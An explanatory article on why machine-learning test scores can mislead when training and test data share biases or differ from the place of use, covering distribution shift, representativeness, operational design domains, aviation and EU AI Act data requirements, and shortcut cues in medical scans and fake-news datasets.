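# Representative test data: when training and test sets share biases and the place of use differs

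## What a test score is meant to show

Machine learning is a way of building a program from examples. To make one that reads handwritten digits, a developer collects images of digits, records which digit each image shows, and runs a procedure that adjusts a model (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) until its answers mostly agree with the recorded ones. A model can fit the images it learned from and still misread new ones, so the developer keeps some images out of training, runs the finished model on them and counts the mistakes. The result is the test score, which people rely on heavily as evidence of how the system will perform in use. How good that evidence is depends largely on where the images came from.

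### Held-out testing and its assumption

The developer splits the pool, which is all the data collected, into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which is kept out of training. The split is usually random. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, treats this method as second-best. In theory, the best test would use a large fresh sample, but collecting one for every model is too expensive, so practitioners hold back part of the data they have and hope it can substitute for a fresh sample.

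For a test score to predict how a model will do on future examples, the test examples and future examples must be independent draws from the same distribution. A distribution describes how often each input occurs with each answer, and "independent" means that one draw has no influence on the next. If the model errs on 5% of what the distribution produces, each test example has a 5% chance of being a mistake, and so does each future example. The share of mistakes in the test set will then be 5% on average, and in a large test set it will rarely be far from that. This argument holds however the model works inside, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

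The argument requires that the model had no chance to adapt to the test examples. Training examples fail this requirement because the training procedure picked the model for its success on them. A developer who tries a hundred models on one test set and keeps the best also violates it, though to a lesser degree, so a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman tells readers to keep test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In practice, however, popular public test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations, according to *Datasets*, yet the damage seems to be small. When Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for two well-known image collections, the models that had done best on the old sets also tended to do best on the new ones, which suggests that they had not merely adapted to the old sets. Every model's score still dropped, by about as much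 as scores had risen over five years of progress. The chapter attributes the drop to the new images coming from a slightly different distribution, even though the team took care to repeat the original procedure.

Keeping test data separate from training data does not prevent a drop in performance when the place of use differs. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a guide to how test results become too optimistic, states the assumption that training and test data come independently from the same distribution, and that this distribution matches the one the model will face in deployment. A random split makes the training and test data alike without making either more like what the system will meet in use. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that when people call the two halves of a split "representative", they mean representative of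 the original dataset. They also quote the statistician David Hand, who thought the assumption that future cases will match the original data "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

A test set therefore serves both as an unbiased check on data the model has not seen and as a stand-in for the real deployment. Carbone (2022), in *When not to use machine learning*, warns that these two uses do not always coincide. Carbone's example comes from the physical sciences, where researchers often train a model on computer simulations, which cost less than laboratory measurements, and then apply it to those measurements. Held-out simulations are a fair check of how the model will perform on new simulations, but they may be a poor guide to how it will perform on laboratory data.

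The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a collection of handwritten digits with training digits by two thousand Census Bureau employees and test digits by five hundred high-school students. Testing a system on the students' digits therefore involved something like a real change of users. MNIST, the best-known version of the collection, mixes the two groups in both its training and test sets. Its test set gives a sound estimate of the error on that particular mixture of employees and students, and many models now get it below 0.5%. That estimate has little bearing on how well the same models would read the handwriting of, say, Dutch pensioners.

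### Sampling error and source error

The source distribution is the frequencies with which inputs and correct answers occur in the process that produced the pool. The deployment distribution is the frequencies with which they occur where people use the system. Write p(x, y) for how often input x occurs with answer y at the source, and q(x, y) for how often the same pair occurs in deployment. Let L(x, y) be the loss, which is 1 if the model gets the pair wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The expected error under each distribution is the loss averaged with that distribution's frequencies:

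S = sum over all pairs of p(x, y) × L(x, y)

D = sum over all pairs of q(x, y) × L(x, y)

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give equivalent definitions under the name "risk". Nobody can compute S or D directly, because nobody has the full table of frequencies. What the developer has is M, the measured error: the number of mistakes on the test set divided by n, the number of test examples. The gap between performance in use and the measured score then splits into two parts:

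D − M = (S − M) + (D − S)

The difference S − M is sampling error, which arises from the chance selection of test examples. The difference D − S is source error, which arises from the mismatch between the place that supplied the data and the place where the system is used. The equation is true by algebra, and it is useful for separating the error that more data can reduce from the error that would remain. Sampling error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples, so four times the data halves it. Source error doesn't depend on n, so adding more examples from the same process doesn't change it.

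Source error also includes faults in a pool's recorded answers, which serve as the correct answers when a model is scored. If the people who labelled the digits regularly mistook a certain style of seven for a one, a model that repeats their mistake is marked correct.

Survey researchers learned about source error from a public failure, the polls that the American magazine *Literary Digest* ran on the 1936 presidential election. The rival pollster George Gallup blamed a misplaced faith in the size of the sample. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, make the same point with an invented example. Two researchers want to learn about all software projects in Brazil, but their list contains only public-sector projects, which in the example tend to be larger and more often open source. Even a large random sample from the list leans towards large, open-source projects,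 just as a test set drawn at random from a pool keeps the pool's biases.

The usual way to report uncertainty about a proportion deals with sampling error alone. It is the 95% confidence interval:

M ± 1.96 × √(M × (1 − M) / n)

With 50 mistakes in 1,000 test examples, M is 5% and the interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. With 5,000 mistakes in 100,000, it runs from about 4.9% to 5.1%. The 95% means that if the developer drew many test sets from the source, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain S. The formula works badly when there are very few mistakes, and with none it gives an interval of zero width. The exact Clopper-Pearson method avoids this. Neither method accounts for D − S. If the error in deployment is 12%, both intervals miss it, and the larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of S.

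This limit goes back to the interval's origins. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) traces the idea to Arthur Bowley, whose early work assumed that every member of the population had the same chance of selection. Later theory required only that each member's chance be known and above zero. Survey statisticians can meet that requirement because they control the selection. A pool exported from one hospital's archive gives patients elsewhere no chance of selection, but the formula still produces an interval from it.

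### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the source distribution and the deployment distribution. It helps to ask which part of the distribution has moved.

Sometimes the inputs change. Liu and colleagues describe a classifier that learned chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. A painted chair is still a chair, so the relation between input and answer stays the same, but kinds of picture that were very rare in the source become common. In symbols, p(x) differs from q(x) while p(y | x) equals q(y | x), where the bar means "given". This is commonly called covariate shift.

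Sometimes the frequency of the answers changes, which is called label shift. A program that tells influenza from a common cold by the symptoms will be given far more influenza cases in January than in June, even if the symptoms of each illness stay the same. Suppose the program misses 20% of influenza cases and wrongly flags 5% of colds. If the source pool holds equal numbers of each, the expected error at the source is 12.5%. The error in use is 6.5% in a quiet month, when one patient in ten has influenza, and 17% in an epidemic, when eight in ten do. Source error can therefore also make a system look worse than it is, as it does in the quiet month.

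The relation between input and answer can also change, which is often called concept shift. In Adult, a popular practice dataset from the 1994 US census, the task is to use facts such as a person's sex and race to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. After three decades of rising wages, a person with the same description is much more likely to earn above that amount, so p(y | x) differs from q(y | x). This change is the hardest of the three to detect because the inputs can look the same as before, and someone has to collect new correct answers to reveal it.

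Real shifts are usually mixtures. Liu and colleagues sort shifts by cause and give spurious correlations their own category. In a spurious correlation, a feature (the spurious cue) is correlated with the answer in the training data for no causal reason, and the correlation changes elsewhere.

### The meanings of "representative"

Developers who worry about source error tend to say they want a representative test set, but "representative" has several meanings. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers about the word in 1979 and 1980 and found that writers used it in incompatible ways. One use was an empty "seal of approval bestowed by the writer", a phrase Baltes and Ralph quote. Another, meaning a typical or ideal specimen, matters little for testing, but the remaining uses matter a good deal.

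A *miniature* has the same proportions as the population. This was the ideal of Anders Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical bureau, who in 1895 presented a survey built on 120,000 forms. As Bethlehem tells it, Kiaer used census figures to choose towns, streets and rural districts so that each industry and region had its proper weight. His method's weakness was that it offered no general way to work out how accurate the results were. A miniature also matches the population only on the features chosen for matching, and matching on many at once soon leaves too few cases for each combination.

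A *random draw* is defined by its procedure, in which chance selects items with known probabilities. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper used Italian census data to show that hand-picked samples could go badly wrong, and it settled the argument among statisticians in favour of random selection. Random selection balances even the features that nobody thought of, but only on average. For example, Baltes and Ralph imagine randomly drawing ten projects from a list that is 70% open source and getting only four open-source projects.

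*Absence of selective forces* is a looser claim, that nothing in how the data came in favoured some cases over others. The classic violation is people declining to answer a survey. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, observe that a known selective force may be correctable, while an unnoticed one is a serious source of bias. The claim is hard to support because selective forces can go unnoticed.

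*Coverage* requires every relevant type to appear in the sample, in any proportion. The pool with equal numbers of influenza and cold patients covers both illnesses, but it is a poor miniature of the patient population in almost any month.

The difference between coverage and miniature matters most for reading a score. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021 and noted which meanings each relied on (a paper could rely on several). They found that 93 relied on coverage and 25 on the miniature. Coverage is a sensible aim, especially if the system should work for small groups as well as large ones. But the overall error on a set built for coverage is an average weighted by proportions that the makers chose, and it estimates the error in use only if those proportions happen to match the ones where the system is used.

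The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines representativeness as similar proportions in the test set and the deployment population, and concludes that nobody can demonstrate it when the population's distribution is unknown. This seems right for a ready-made dataset, but it is too strong for a sample that the tester draws at random from the population itself. Random selection supports inferences about proportions that nobody knows in advance, which was the purpose of Bowley's and Neyman's work. In machine learning, however, part of the population of interest lies in the future, where no one can sample it.

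From here on, "representative sample" means a miniature of the deployment distribution, in which situations occur about as often as they do in deployment. Random drawing is one way to get such a sample. Coverage is a separate property and is still called "coverage". One obstacle to a trustworthy test is shared bias. When the training and test data were collected and labelled in the same way, the same distortions appear in both, and a system can score high but fail where people use it. The other obstacle is rare critical cases. Even a sample that closely matches the deployment distribution can contain none of the rare situations in which a failure could do serious harm.

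## Describing the place of use before collecting test data

Testers can neither build nor recognise a representative sample until someone has written down the deployment distribution. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who tries it on 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both calculated correctly, but nobody had told them where the customer would use the classifier. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the expected accuracy is 90.7%.

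### Units, conditions and frequencies

A description of the place of use starts with the unit, the thing that counts as one case. Suppose a pedestrian detector's camera records ten images a second. Someone who waits at a crossing for thirty seconds appears in 300 images, while someone who steps out from behind a van may appear in ten. A detector that always finds the first person and never finds the second has an error rate of about 3% if the unit is the image, but 50% if the unit is the encounter with a person. The encounter seems the better choice, since the purpose is to avoid hitting people. Testers face the same choice in medicine (scan or patient) and with chatbots (message or conversation). The unit also affects the confidence interval, which assumes independent test examples, because 300 images of one person are far from independent.

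The tester then lists the conditions that could change how well the system performs, such as light, weather and type of road. It is hard to know how finely to divide these conditions into classes. Wiesbrock adapts a rule from conventional software testing, in which the tester keeps dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic effort, and the tester also needs some idea of where the system fails. The rule still helps the tester decide what to divide first. For example, splitting "night" into lit and unlit streets probably matters more than splitting it into hours.

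Each condition needs limits, for example the heaviest rain in which the detector has to work. Some limits depend on other conditions. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. They find that experts can often state the range of a single condition but struggle to specify such links in advance, so expert descriptions tend to be incomplete. They instead derive the limits from recorded data, by drawing a region around each recorded operating point and treating the combined regions as the domain. This can capture links that nobody thought to write down. However, conditions that the recordings missed may fall outside the domain, and the method doesn't show how often conditions occur, because recording the same conditions repeatedly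 doesn't change the boundaries.

The tester therefore still has to estimate how often each condition occurs. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose using representative real-world data if available or, failing that, data from a reference simulation, then a physical argument for the shape of the distribution, and finally expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none of these is available, the developer flags the condition as undefined.

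Published statistics often use a different unit from the one the tester chose. A weather archive gives the share of hours with rain, but the tester of the pedestrian detector needs the share of encounters with rain. If it rains for 10% of the hours and half as many people are out walking when it does, about 5% of encounters happen in rain.

Stefani and colleagues also have developers record where each estimate came from and why they chose it. In their application, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, one condition is the time left until two aircraft are closest. They assume that all values are equally common, because the time runs down steadily while the system records at fixed intervals. For the aircraft's rate of climb or descent, they assume a bell curve, based on expert knowledge of how aircraft normally fly. The first assumption has a much firmer basis than the second, which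 a later reader can see only because the reasons were recorded.

### Why combinations matter

In this invented example, 20% of a pedestrian detector's encounters happen at night, 20% in rain and 20% on country roads. A developer assembles a test set of 1,000 encounters with exactly these shares.

| Light | Weather | Road | Encounters in use, per 1,000 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Town | 540 | 580 |
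| Night | Dry | Town | 120 | 80 |
| Day | Rain | Town | 120 | 80 |
| Day | Dry | Country | 120 | 80 |
| Night | Rain | Town | 20 | 60 |
| Night | Dry | Country | 20 | 60 |
| Day | Rain | Country | 20 | 60 |
| Night | Rain | Country | 40 | 0 |

The test set matches the place of use on each condition and each pair of conditions. In both columns, for instance, 60 encounters in 1,000 happen at night in rain. But the test set contains no encounter on a country road at night in rain. If the detector misses 50% of pedestrians in that combination and 2% in every other, it misses 3.9% of pedestrians in use and 2.0% on the test set. About half of the misses in use would then come from the untested combination.

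Multiplying the separate frequencies doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the conditions as independent. It gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 encounters in 1,000 instead of 40. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, point out that road conditions are rarely independent. For example, fog and heavy rain may occur only in certain regions or seasons, and traffic is typically lighter at night. They recommend that testers who don't know the dependencies and have to assume independence check how much their conclusions change under different assumptions.

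Measuring every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. Ten conditions with three levels each make 59,049 combinations, so the tester has to decide which dependencies matter.

### The operational design domain and the operational profile

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions under which designers intend a system to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the list includes weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features. Engineers in that field usually develop the list from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) starts instead from the data that an aircraft system processes and the parameters that describe those data.

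The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes operating conditions at two levels in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. The "operational domain" describes the conditions for the whole system, and the ODD describes them in more detail for the machine-learning part. The ODD can include conditions that a pilot would not list, such as image contrast or blur from a vibrating camera.

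A system may encounter conditions it was not designed for. ISO 34503, an international standard for automated driving, therefore distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions that a vehicle may encounter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure representativeness only where the two overlap. This is reasonable for estimating performance within the design limits. But if 5% of trips go beyond those limits, the score does not cover them, and the operator needs a way to notice when the system has left its ODD.

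An ODD in this basic form lists conditions without their frequencies. Software engineers already had a method that included them. In 1993 John Musa, who worked on software reliability at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the operational profile, a list of the operations that users carry out with a program and the probability of each. If 80% of the transactions at a cash machine are withdrawals, 15% are balance checks and 5% are PIN changes, testers run the operations in those proportions, and the observed failure rate estimates the failure rate in use. The designers of a cash machine know every operation because they wrote the menu, but there is no complete list of the scenes that a car's camera will record. A machine-learning tester therefore needs both an ODD, to define the range of situations, and probabilities like those in an operational profile.

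### Representativeness and coverage

A test set can have coverage, which standards often call completeness, without being representative. If the developer of the pedestrian detector collects 125 encounters for each of the eight combinations, the set covers all of them. But the expected error on this set is 8.0%, about twice the 3.9% in use, because the dangerous combination makes up 12.5% of the set and only 4% of real encounters.

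A representative sample can also lack coverage. Suppose one encounter in 5,000 happens in snow at night. A sample of 1,000 encounters with exactly the same proportions would include 0.2 of these, which in practice means none. If the developer draws the 1,000 at random, there is about an 82% chance that none of them happened in snow at night.

Stefani and colleagues found a gap between the two properties in real development data, 1.97 million rows from simulations of aircraft on course for a near-collision. They divided the possible difference in altitude, up to 2,800 feet either way, into 100 intervals. The data covered about 90% of the intervals, but most of it lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was a bell curve spread over the whole range. The result was a "fail" on one measure of mismatch and "good" on another. The target was the team's own assumption, and the earlier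 experiments that produced the data were not designed to match it. Even so, the case shows that a coverage percentage reveals little about frequencies.

### Requirements in standards and law

Under EASA's guidance, applicants must show that their data are representative and complete. For representativeness, they must verify that the data are independent draws from the possible inputs, "according to the right distribution". The guidance suggests goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution. It also tells applicants to set the requirements for choosing a technique before they choose one, so that they don't pick a technique to justify data they already have. For completeness, applicants can divide the range of conditions into boxes and count the data points in each.

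EASA acknowledges that reliable information about real frequencies is hard to get, and that tests on simple quantities such as altitude or brightness may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. Stefani and colleagues note that EASA also sets no numerical threshold for a good enough match. They tried one of the suggested goodness-of-fit tests, the chi-squared test, and found it unusable on their data because, with so many rows, it rejected the match over even negligible differences.

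ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, includes representativeness, completeness and the independence of datasets among its data properties. In the definition that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quote, representative data have a distribution that corresponds to the environment and are "free of biases". Few real datasets could meet the second part literally. The same team takes portability, understandability and auditability from the terms and concepts in the first part of ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for machine learning in general. These properties are useful for inspecting a dataset, but a dataset can have all three and still have the wrong proportions.

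Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for data quality in "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. (Developers use validation data to compare versions of a model during development.) The data must also reflect the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system. The article gives no figure for "sufficiently", so a provider has to use a description of that setting to argue that its data are representative enough.

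These duties do not apply yet. Authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Most high-risk duties were due to start that day, but the EU postponed them in amendments that received the Council's final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

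Aviation follows a separate route. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

### Two ways to handle unknown frequencies

Wiesbrock's method, published in September 2026, is for cases where the table of combinations is too large to fill in by hand. Its worked example is automatic train operation. The analyst first writes an ontology, a structured list of what can occur in the ODD (tracks, signals, weather, vehicles on a crossing) and the properties each can have. The possible combinations of properties divide the ODD into classes of situations, and every class needs a probability.

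The usual tool for this is a Bayesian network, which stores a table of probabilities for each condition given the conditions that influence it. In a large domain, these tables become unmanageable. Wiesbrock asks the analyst only for the separate frequency of each condition and simple functions describing how some conditions vary with others, and algorithms then calculate the full network. The functions are needed because the separate frequencies alone fit many different tables, including both columns of the pedestrian example.

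Testers then draw classes at random according to their probabilities and turn each into a concrete test case. By standard formulas, they need roughly 15,400 cases to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence. Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough frequency models did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which chooses combinations to keep the number of tests small, regardless of how common each combination is. But if the analyst has misjudged how often rain and darkness coincide, extra test cases won't reveal the mistake.

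A correct overall average can also hide a failure in one group. Wiesbrock imagines a rule that a train's detector may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. The detector misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, with test cases drawn from the situations in which that group appears.

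Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (November 2025) estimate uncertain frequencies by combining a prior belief about each combination of conditions with counts from real operation. Suppose experts believe that 4% of encounters happen on country roads at night in rain, but only 1 of 100 recorded encounters did. If the belief carries as much weight as 5 observations, the estimate is (5 × 0.04 + 1) / 105, or 1.1%. If it carries as much weight as 20, the estimate is 1.5%. Since the right weight is a matter of judgement, the method uses a range of weights and reports a range for the mismatch between the test scenarios and the place of use.

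Their demonstration has 32 combinations of road conditions and 1,600 artificial scenarios, which deliberately over-represent difficult conditions. They report a mismatch of 0.001 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the scenarios highly representative. That conclusion is doubtful, because the paper's tables and multipliers imply a mismatch of about 0.11 between the scenarios and the road frequencies the team assumed at the outset. The reported values also change with the weight of the prior belief just as they would if the team had used the scenarios' own counts in place of observations from the road. If it did, the calculation largely compared the scenarios with themselves.

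The reported range is also narrower than the real uncertainty, because it reflects doubt about the weight of the belief but leaves out chance variation in the observations. With 1 case in 100, the exact 95% interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, compared with the reported 1.1% to 1.5%. Reporting a range is still sound. The team also identifies a problem for future work. The test scenarios and the description of the place of use often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases they share.

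### Must the training data be representative too?

Representativeness is hard to establish for even one dataset, so some engineers would require it only of the test set. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) discuss this proposal in their white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, where they also doubt whether anyone could prove representativeness for an unknown population. They call the proposal "still very controversial" among the members of their working group, who came from the aviation, rail and car industries.

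The argument for the proposal is that certifiers rely on evidence from the test set, and a sound test set provides that evidence whatever data the model was trained on. Developers can also have good reasons to train on unrepresentative data. For example, they may include far more night-time pedestrians than a car would encounter, so that the model has enough examples to learn from.

The white paper objects that if nobody checks the training data, developers may discover a weak training set only at the final test, when fixing it costs more. It adds that dropping the requirement removes one level of verification and so increases the overall risk. EASA's guidance and Article 10 both take the stricter approach and apply their requirements to training, validation and test data.

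The proposal's supporters are right about what a score means, but the objections concern the safety of the whole process. Those objections are stronger when the test set is itself doubtful, as the white paper suggests it often will be. Checking the training data might then reveal a gap that testing missed, though this is much less likely if the developer compares both datasets with the same faulty description of the place of use.

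## How the test set comes to share the training data's faults

If the training and test sets come from one pool, comparing them reveals little about the faults of either. A random split assigns examples by chance, so anything that makes up 5% of the pool, whether night scenes, wrong labels or spurious cues, will make up about 5% of each set. Any kind of case missing from the pool will be missing from both sets.

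A model that has learned one of these faults therefore scores higher on the test because of it. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) point out in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* that a model that relies on a spurious cue works well on any data that contains the same cue. Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that even a model with no errors on such held-out data carries the bias of the dataset. Cross-validation, which repeats the split until every example has served once as test data, doesn't help, because every repetition draws on the same pool. In the earlier equation, the fault is part of the source distribution, so its effect falls under source error.

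### A mark on the scan

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 chest scans, half of them from patients with a disease. One of the hospital's scanners prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Staff send most patients with the disease to that scanner and most others elsewhere, so the presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis on 95% of the scans. Model A uses only the mark, while Model B uses signs of the disease and is right 80% of the time everywhere. The developer holds out 2,000 of the scans at random for testing, and later tries both models on 2,000 scans from a clinic where the mark matches the diagnosis only half the time.

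| | Mark agrees | Mark disagrees | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scans | 1,900 | 100 | |
| Model A right | 1,900 | 0 | 95% |
| Model B right | 1,520 | 80 | 80% |
| Scans from the clinic | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Model A right | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Model B right | 800 | 800 | 80% |

On the held-out scans, A scores about 95%, give or take 1 point, and B about 80%, give or take 2. The intervals are far apart, so the developer picks A with confidence. At the clinic, A does no better than chance. The test overstated A's accuracy by 45 points and also ranked the two models wrongly. Testing on another 200,000 scans from the same source would narrow A's interval to about a tenth of a point either way, still centred on 95%.

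Training also tends to favour the mark. If errors in the mark and in B's reading are independent, the two conflict on 23% of the scans. The mark is right and the reading wrong on 19% of all scans, and the reverse is true on 4%. Because the mark is right in about five out of six conflicts, a procedure that minimises training mistakes does no better by also using B's yes-or-no answers.

A developer who suspected the mark and erased it from every scan would lower the best possible score from 95% to 80%. Jones and Glocker prove a general version of this for the ideal case of unlimited data. If the test and training data have the same distribution, preventing a model from using a predictive cue can't raise its score, and lowers it whenever the cue adds information about the recorded answer. They offer this as an explanation for why methods that remove information about a patient's sex or race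 haven't consistently improved results on held-out data.

The held-out scans do contain evidence against A, which gets all 100 conflicting scans wrong. But someone has to think of the mark before they can sort the scans by it, and if the mark had agreed every time, there would be no conflicting scans.

A mild shift leaves the ranking intact, because A beats B wherever the mark agrees with the diagnosis more than 80% of the time. This fits the rebuilt image tests described earlier, where the better models mostly stayed better, and *Datasets* cites later work that found the same stability across a much wider range of shifts. The ranking can change when models differ in how much they depend on a cue that then fails, or on a part of the population that the pool happens to contain. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) reports an experiment of the second kind, using datasets deliberately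 damaged so that they no longer reflected the whole of the rarer class. Testing on held-out data from these datasets favoured models that fitted the surviving examples too closely and penalised models that would have worked for the whole class.

### One device, site or publisher for each answer

Cues like the mark can arise from good medical practice. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* describes how doctors who suspect interstitial lung disease, a scarring of the lungs, may order a scan optimised to confirm it, while other patients get a generic one. The type of scan then reveals the doctor's suspicion. Ferrer and colleagues report that in speech research it is rather common for patients and healthy volunteers to be recorded in different rooms or under different conditions. DataEval gives a military example, in which images from a targeting system include the display's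 aiming marks. The marks tend to appear once an operator has already found a target, so a model can learn to find the marks instead of the target.

The closest real counterpart to the invented scans is a collection of news articles. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors. All 21,417 real articles came from the Reuters news agency, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. On a random split, a simple model that weighs individual words and word pairs reached an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fakes that the model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.)

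Removing the agency's name and all duplicate articles lowered the score by only about one point. House style remained, with words such as "said" and the names of weekdays indicating Reuters, and "video" and "featured image" indicating the other outlets. Verma then deleted the thousand most indicative words, and the score was still 0.93. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to clean a pool by finding and erasing a single mark, because the cue here was spread over the whole text.

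The ranking reversed here too. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, beat the best of the simple models on the random split, 0.999 to 0.991. Verma then trained both on some topics and tested them on others, keeping the proportion of fakes equal, and the simple model scored 0.94 to DistilBERT's 0.69. DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on validation data from the training topics, so the usual procedure would not have revealed the problem. Verma attributes the reversal to the stronger model learning the publishers' styles more thoroughly. The topics were also tied to particular sections and sub-publications, so the test changed several things at once, but the reversal appeared in all five runs with different random starts.

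A tester can look for this kind of fault by checking where the examples with each label came from. If the examples of sick and healthy patients, or of true and false statements, came from different sources, the model may have learned to tell the sources apart. If all the data came from a single device, the model can't use the device as a cue, but the test can't show how the model handles any other device.

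### People, places and years missing from the pool

TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech from the late 1980s, was an early standard test for speech recognition and came already divided into training and test data. *Datasets* reports that most of its 630 speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. TIMIT's makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or with what the documentation calls abnormalities of speech or hearing, but left those recordings off the published disc. Scores on TIMIT's test data therefore could not show how well a recogniser worked for those speakers.

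The size of the resulting error is simple to write down. If a missing group makes up a share g of the cases in use, and the model's error rate is e₁ for that group and e₀ for everyone else, then

source error = g × (e₁ − e₀)

Suppose a recogniser gets 6% of sentences wrong for speakers like those in the pool and 30% wrong for speakers with a foreign accent, who make up 15% of callers. The error rate is 6% on the test set but 9.6% in use. The tester has to get both the share of callers with a foreign accent (g) and the error rate for them (e₁) from outside the pool.

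Groups can also be present in the data but underrepresented. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) reports that about 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag attribute such gaps to how data are collected. Data gathered through a smartphone app, for instance, include fewer old and poor people. Language systems have the same problem with dialects. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) imagine a welfare office that replaces its staff with a chatbot trained on the prestigious form of a language, when the people who most need the office speak only a colloquial one. To find such gaps, it helps to ask what someone had to own, know or agree to in order to end up in the data.

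Data from a single year can cause similar problems. In Adult, the 1994 census data mentioned earlier, almost all the women earned less than the $50,000 cutoff, so a model that answers "below" for nearly every woman is nearly always right about them. *Datasets* reports that a standard model is about 85% accurate on Adult overall and nearly 93% accurate for women. A tester who has only this data might conclude that the model works especially well for women, but the higher figure is probably due in good part to 1994 wages and the choice of cutoff.

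If the system has to predict the future, randomly splitting a pool that spans several years causes a further problem. The model can train on January and March and be tested on February, which is usually easier than forecasting because it has seen the months on either side. The tester should therefore compare the dates of the training and test sets, and also compare the dates of the whole pool with the period of use.

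### Labels from the same people or the same proxy

If labellers make the same kind of mistake throughout the data, a model that repeats the mistake can score higher than one that gets the answer right. Imagine 1,000 patients from a group that doctors tend to underdiagnose. 400 are ill, but the records show only 300 of them as ill. A model that has learned the doctors' habits matches every record and scores 100%, although it misses 100 sick patients. A model that detects the disease perfectly differs from 100 records and scores 90%.

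Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, raised this problem about a well-known study of chest X-rays. The study found that models wrongly reported "no finding" more often for historically underserved groups, and concluded that the models underdiagnose them. Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the test data came from random splits, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. An unfair model might then show no gap between groups, and a fair model might show one, as in the example above. They argued that this kind of test couldn't settle whether the models were fair. The labels were also weak because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports. For "no finding" in one of the datasets, its agreement with labels made by radiologists had an F1 of only 0.76.

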